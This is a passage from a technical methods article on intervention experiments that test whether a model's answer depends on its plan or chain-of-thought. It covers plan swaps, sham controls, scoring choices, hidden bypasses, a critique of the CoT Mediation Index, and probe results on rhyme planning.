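|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | No text, or a vector of zeros | The missing plan, unless training included some | A fallback hides the plan's influence, or the gap disrupts the generator |
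| Average | The mean of many plan vectors, or one general instruction for every question | The exact vector, since real plans may never lie near the mean | The mean may resemble a real plan with a middling answer |
| Noise | Random numbers, or shuffled words | Almost everything | Disruption looks like lost information |
| Another question's plan | "12 × 5 = 60", from a question about boxes | The pairing | The generator may reject an obvious mismatch, or make errors by following it |
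| Minimal edit | "80 × 3 = 240" | The conflict over the speed | The generator may treat the edit as a typing error and correct it |

*Evidence-RL* (2026), which replaces parts of a model's internal representation of an image, explains why the first three differ. It treats each vector as the sum of a baseline that fits the context and the content that bears on the answer. If the plan vector is (10, −1) for 180 and (10, 1) for 240, the 10 is the baseline and the second number is the content. Replacing either vector with their average, (10, 0), removes the content and keeps the baseline, whereas replacing it with zeros removes both. A generator that fails on zeros may therefore have needed only the baseline. But if the content value rises steadily with the answer, the generator might read the average as 210.

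In at least one comparison, the choice of replacement affected the size of the effects more than which steps had them. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied models that reason through six vectors before they answer. On one model, they compared six replacements, including zeros, averages and added noise. The steps that affected the most answers were similar under all six, but the weaker or noisier replacements changed fewer answers. They used zeros for their main results because zeros need no tuning, but they warn that such strong changes may push the model outside its normal range.

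If a replacement is random, the experimenter should use the same draw in every condition. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws each random replacement once and reuses it, so a difference between two conditions can't come from different random draws.

A successful swap can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues, who found that inserting activations can change behaviour through a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A plan the planner wrote for a real question is probably less likely to activate such a pathway than a vector an experimenter constructed.

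### Copying or calculating

A plan that contradicts itself can separate copying from calculation. The experimenter keeps the 60 km/h question and supplies "80 × 3 = 250".

| Answer | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| 250 | The result written in the plan |
| 240 | A calculation from the plan's 80 and 3 |
| 180 | The question |
| Any other number | A failed calculation, or disruption |

An answer of 250 is strong evidence of copying. An answer of 240 shows that the generator can calculate from the plan, but it may do so only because the stated result looks wrong. It therefore helps to also test the plan "The distance is 240 km", which leaves out the calculation, and the plan "80 × 3", which leaves out the result.

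Harder multiplication can show whether the generator ordinarily copies the result from the plan or calculates it. Suppose that on 100 questions like 347 × 86, the generator gets 95 right when the plan includes the result, and 30 right when the experimenter deletes the result but leaves the two numbers. On at least 65 questions, its correct answer depended on the stated result. If it got 95 right in both conditions, it may have been copying or calculating when the plan was complete, and only the contradictory plan could help decide which.

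### Sham controls

A sham plan changes the form of the plan but keeps its content. For "60 × 3 = 180", it could be "3 × 60 = 180" or "Three hours at 60 km/h is 180 km." Neither should change the answer. If plans with changed content, such as "80 × 3 = 240", change the answer on 60 of 100 questions and sham plans change it on 55, most of the effect may come from the generator's sensitivity to wording.

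Latent plans can't be reworded, but as a control the experimenter can add a random vector as large as the difference between the two plans. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) used a similar size-matched control. In Gemma-2-9B, removing internal features shared by the model's written reasoning and its predictions lowered the probability of the answer by 0.77. Removing three control sets, one of them matched for size, lowered it by only 0.002 to 0.041, so the effect is unlikely to be general disruption.

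A plan also gives the generator more text to process, and the extra computation might help regardless of the text's content. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, therefore recommends six conditions. One is an ordinary baseline. Two change the written reasoning or the internal states in a targeted way, and each has a matched control that uses similar computation without the relevant content. The last only adds computation. In the train example, it could be a row of dots as long as the plan. If the dots raised accuracy as much as the plan did, the plan's gain wouldn't be evidence that its content helped. If they raised it less, the cause could be the missing content or the strangeness of the dots.

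### Scoring the output

Accuracy can miss an effect that is too small to change the answer. With the 60 km/h question and the plan "80 × 3 = 240", the probability of 240 might rise from 0.02 to 0.40 while 180 stays the most probable answer, so a generator that always writes its top answer would still write 180. The log-probability of 240 would rise by ln(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0. But a rise from 0.0001 to 0.002 gives the same 3.0 and would hardly ever change an output, so the experimenter should report the probabilities too.

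The share of answers that match the swapped plan is usually the easiest score to interpret. It needs a baseline, because the generator might sometimes write 240 without that plan. Jia and Mu did a similar check on text by counting how many of their inserted words reappeared in the continuation. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of these words than those that recovered, so the errors were not a coincidence.

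Scores that depend on a judgement about the model's reasoning are much less stable. Jia and Mu used another language model to judge whether, in each recovery, the model silently bypassed the altered step or explicitly corrected it. Across four versions of the judge's instructions, the share of the same 15,336 recoveries judged to be bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number in the train answer can be checked without such a judge.

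An average over models and hints could also come out near zero even if the reasoning mattered in every case, because effects in opposite directions cancel. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) planted hints in questions and measured how they changed the probability of each answer, both directly and indirectly through the written reasoning. The indirect effect was generally larger with one kind of hint, and the direct effect was usually larger with another. With the second kind, the indirect effect in Qwen3-32B was consistently negative, so the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely or otherwise counteracted the hint.

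The experimenter should report the effect for each question as well as the average, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a plan swap raises the probability of the target answer by 0.5 on half of the questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest. The average effect is 0, but the average absolute effect is 0.5. Sampling error inflates the average absolute effect, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. With 20 outputs per run and a true probability of 0.5 in both runs, it would be about 0.13 even if the plan had no effect. The same calculation on the sham plans gives a fair baseline for comparison.

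Li and colleagues avoid cancellation by counting every changed answer. They also feed the model the correct answer one token at a time and use KL divergence to measure how far each prediction shifts. This detects shifts that don't change the answer, though it doesn't show their direction.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling the questions, because repeated outputs from one question are not independent tests. A thousand outputs from five questions can give a precise result for those five and still poorly predict results on other questions.

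### Hidden bypasses

These tests all assume that the experimenter controls every route from the input to the generator. Three kinds of connection can make that assumption false.

The planner and the generator may share an encoder that processes the question or image once for both. Changing the encoder's input then changes what both modules receive. To make a plan swap, the experimenter has to encode two questions separately and send one result to the planner and the other to the generator.

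A generator may also reuse the attention cache from an earlier pass over the question, so deleting the question's text doesn't remove the information. CVRR prevents such reuse by discarding the image's cache.

The third connection, which is harder to see, runs through the model's internal states at the plan's positions. If a written plan follows the question in one prompt, the model can attend to the question as it processes each word of the plan, so these states can contain information from the question that the plan's text doesn't. Blocking the answer from attending to the question doesn't fully close the bypass, because the answer can still get 60 km/h from these states. The experimenter also has to stop the plan's positions from attending to the question, or process the plan in a separate pass without the question.

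The same problem affects latent reasoning within one model. In the models that Li and colleagues tested, the answer and every latent step after the first depend on the question and the earlier steps. If an experimenter replaces step 2, step 3 can use the question to restore the lost information. If replacing one step has little effect, this repair may be the reason.

If the planner and generator are separate modules, the experimenter can give the generator a saved plan and a fixed question, and change only the question that the planner last processed. With sampling turned off, the output should stay the same. If it changes, the planner's question has reached the generator through a cache, a shared encoder or some other route that the experimenter missed.

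### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, propose a single score for how much an answer depends on chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, the steps in the text before it. They run a model on one prompt with the reasoning and one without it. Then, at one layer at a time, they overwrite the internal states at the reasoning's positions with states from the run without reasoning. They measure two drops in the log-probability of a reference answer y:

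Δ_cot = max(0, log P(y | intact) − log P(y | reasoning positions overwritten))

Δ_ctrl = max(0, log P(y | intact) − log P(y | other positions overwritten))

The second drop is a control. It uses the same number of random positions outside the reasoning and averages over several draws. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for a layer is:

CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

The index is 0 if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and its denominator is never smaller than 0.001. The bypass score is 1 − CMI.

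On 20 StrategyQA questions, the average index over all layers was low for every model. It was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and 0 for Qwen3-4B. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, so at least one is probably a mistake. On 20 GSM8K problems, DialoGPT-large's scores ranged from 0 to 0.868, and five were 0. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 17 of 20 scores were 0 and the highest was 0.0092. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models can produce plausible reasoning while largely bypassing it.

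The prompts don't support that conclusion well. The reasoning came from the datasets, so the main tests don't show how the models treat steps they wrote themselves. For TruthfulQA, the prompt with reasoning contained only the instruction "Let's think step by step" and then the answer. Scores near 0 are expected there because the prompt contained no reasoning to bypass.

The control has a problem too, because nothing changes when it overwrites the question's positions. Both prompts begin with the same question, and these models process text from left to right, so the states at those positions are the same in both runs. Since the question never changes, neither the control nor any other part of the index can measure how much the answer depends on it. A bypass score of 1 means only that the method found no drop specific to the reasoning.

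### What the index reports when the routes are redundant

Δ_cot measures the effect of removing the plan on a logarithmic scale, so it can miss the plan's influence when the question alone is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the generator, given the question, answers 180 with probability 0.96 with or without the plan. Overwriting the plan's positions doesn't change that probability, so Δ_cot and the index are both 0 and the bypass score is 1. In this case, generator A, which follows every plan it receives, would get the same score as generator B, which ignores them all.

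With partial redundancy, the score can depend mostly on the control. If overwriting the plan lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, Δ_cot is ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054. With a control drop of 0.01, the index is 0.044/0.064, or 0.69. With a control drop of 0.05, it is only 0.004/0.104, or 0.04, although the plan's effect is the same. A negligible Δ_cot of 0.002 gives an index of 1 if the control drop is 0. The index measures how specific an effect is to the reasoning, so it can be high or low for an effect of any size.

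Averaging over layers lowers the score further. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a model may read the reasoning in early layers and move the information elsewhere, so that overwriting the reasoning's positions in later layers has no effect. If a 32-layer generator has finished copying information from the plan by layer 8, the average index can't exceed 0.25, even if the answer depends entirely on the plan. The index also treats negative drops as 0, so it can't detect reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely.

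Swapping in states from a different plan would fix the main fault. The experimenter could run the generator on the 60 km/h question with the plan "80 × 3 = 240", save the states at the plan's positions, insert them into the ordinary run, and measure how much the probability of 240 rises. The two plans should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Both runs should use the same question so that the inserted states don't carry information about a different question.

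### Stricter tests for a mediator

Wang argues that researchers should study reasoning mainly through a model's internal states rather than its written steps, and sets five tests that a candidate state has to pass:

- It predicts the answer before the decisive written step appears.
- Removing it does more harm than a matched sham.
- Inserting the correct state into a failing run helps more than inserting a random one.
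- The effect clearly exceeds that of the strongest sham.
- Keeping the state and corrupting the text does less harm than keeping the text and removing the state.

On GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the school mathematics problems, removing the candidate states lowered the score by 8.6 points more than the sham did, and inserting them raised it by 6.3 points more. The last comparison favoured the internal states by 4.9 points. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, Wang made the written plan control which documents the model retrieved. Removal and insertion still had effects of 5.0 and 2.7 points, but the last comparison now favoured the text by 1.9 points. The written plan mattered more when the system couldn't retrieve the right documents without it.

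A state that passes all five of these demanding tests is a good candidate for a mediator. But a plan can fail the removal test and still determine every answer, as generator A's plans do. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. Passing the removal test should therefore count as evidence that a plan is a mediator, but failing it should not rule the plan out.

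### Information that the generator doesn't use

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal states. A successful probe shows that those states contain the information, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of the model's future outputs even though counting requires no plan.

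In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the difference on rhyming couplets. If the first line ends in "fright", the model has to end the second with a rhyme such as "night". They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the model's state at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, these probes clearly outperformed probes at the next position.

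They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a run that called for a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the new rhyme when the replacement covered all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line 1 | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the copy at the line break. In that model, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. Replacing the state at the last word with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme, so the switches depend on the content of the inserted states. The rates come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and the intervals are wide for some models,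 but the gap at the line break is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

The line break resembles a plan, and the last word of the first line resembles the raw input, which stays available. Ma and Rui's result shows that in the Qwen and Llama models, the copy of the rhyme information at the line break doesn't determine the rhyme while the original at the last word is available. The copy may have formed only because that position attends to the rhyming word, or it could be a fallback that the models would use if the last word were missing. Ma and Rui didn't test whether it is a fallback, but an experimenter could do so by disrupting the state at the last word and then swapping the one at the line break.

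A probe that predicts a model's behaviour may not offer a way to change it. Jia and Mu's probes could often predict whether a model would bypass, correct or follow an altered step. But pushing the model's states along the direction the probe had found didn't reliably change the behaviour in 11,556 outputs. Pushing along eight directions at once changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

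### What a large mediated effect means

If moving a plan from one question to another also moves the answer, the generator may have read the answer from the plan or worked it out from the plan's contents. A person can usually see whether a written plan contains the answer, and the experimenter can train a small probe to decode it from a latent plan.

The probe has to be too weak to do the task itself. A probe that can multiply could get 240 from a plan that contains only 80 and 3. To check for this, the experimenter can train the same kind of probe on a representation of the two numbers alone. If that probe recovers the product, success on the plan is not evidence that the plan stores the answer. The test questions should also use numbers that the probe didn't see in training, because otherwise it may have memorized which plans go with which answers.

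If the mediated effect is large but a probe can't find the answer in the plan, this suggests that the generator did some of the reasoning, although the plan may store the answer in a form that the probe can't read. If the probe does find the answer, the generator could be reading it out, but this doesn't prove that it is, because the plan may also contain the numbers needed to compute the answer. The experimenter can then alter only the part of the plan vector that the probe reads and see whether the output changes, using a random change of the same size as a control. Jia and Mu's results show why an edit that leaves the output unchanged wouldn't be conclusive.

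Another approach is to block the generator's intermediate steps. Hanna and Ameisen studied sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In some Qwen models, internal features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an". Multiplying these features by five made a correct "an" much more likely where the model had failed, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effect was much weaker when they froze the model's other features, so that the "accountant" features could act only directly on the next word. This suggests that much of the effect had passed through intermediate features.

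The same test on a latent plan could show whether the plan affects the output almost directly. If the plan still has its effect despite the freeze, the generator is probably reading out the answer. If the effect disappears, the generator processes the plan first, but that processing might only convert a stored answer, such as 240, into words.

### What a large direct effect means

If the generator is given the 80 km/h question with the old plan and answers 240, the new number came from the question. The generator may have multiplied 80 by 3, but it could also have reached 240 without reasoning about the journey. The answer may appear in the question, the generator may have memorized the problem during training, or it may multiply any two numbers it finds.

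Small changes to the question can expose these shortcuts. "A train covers 60 km in 3 hours; how fast does it go?" keeps the numbers but changes the operation, so a generator that always multiplies would answer 180 instead of 20. Adding an irrelevant number, such as the train's age, tests whether the generator uses only the relevant quantities. Unusual values, such as 73 km/h for 17 hours, make a memorized answer unlikely. In every test, the experimenter should keep the old plan or use a blank one, so that a correct answer can't come from a new plan.

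Passing these checks shows that the generator can solve such questions from the input, but not that it does so when it has a correct plan.

### From results to conclusions

| Result | Supported conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers follow swapped plans, and blanking the plan changes little | The generator can follow plans and has a fallback | Whether it copies or calculates |
| Answers follow swapped plans, and accuracy collapses when the plan is blank | The output depends on the plan's content | How much of the collapse is disruption |
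| Answers ignore both swapped plans and minimal edits, and blanking changes little | No evidence that the generator uses its plan on these questions | Whether it would on harder ones |
| Answers ignore swapped plans but follow minimal edits | The generator uses plans that fit the question | How large a mismatch it tolerates |
| Zeros or noise cause failure, but another question's plan changes nothing | The generator needs an input of the usual kind, not the plan's specific content | Whether it rejects obvious mismatches |
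| Rewording changes answers as often as a swap does | The effect may come from form rather than content | Whether the answers match the swapped plan |
| "80 × 3 = 250" produces 250 | The generator copies the result from the plan | Whether it also copies on other kinds of question |
| "80 × 3", with no result, produces 240 | The generator can calculate from the plan | Whether it calculates when the plan states a result |
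| Only the new question with its own plan produces the new answer | The generator combines the two sources | What each one contributes |
| A probe finds the answer in the plan, but swaps and edits have no effect | The information is present but doesn't determine the output under these conditions | Whether it serves as a fallback |
| The new question with the old plan produces the new answer, and the shortcut checks succeed | The generator can solve the problem from the question | Whether it does so when the plan agrees |
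| The output changes with the planner's question while the saved plan and the generator's question stay fixed | A hidden bypass exists | Which connection carries the information |
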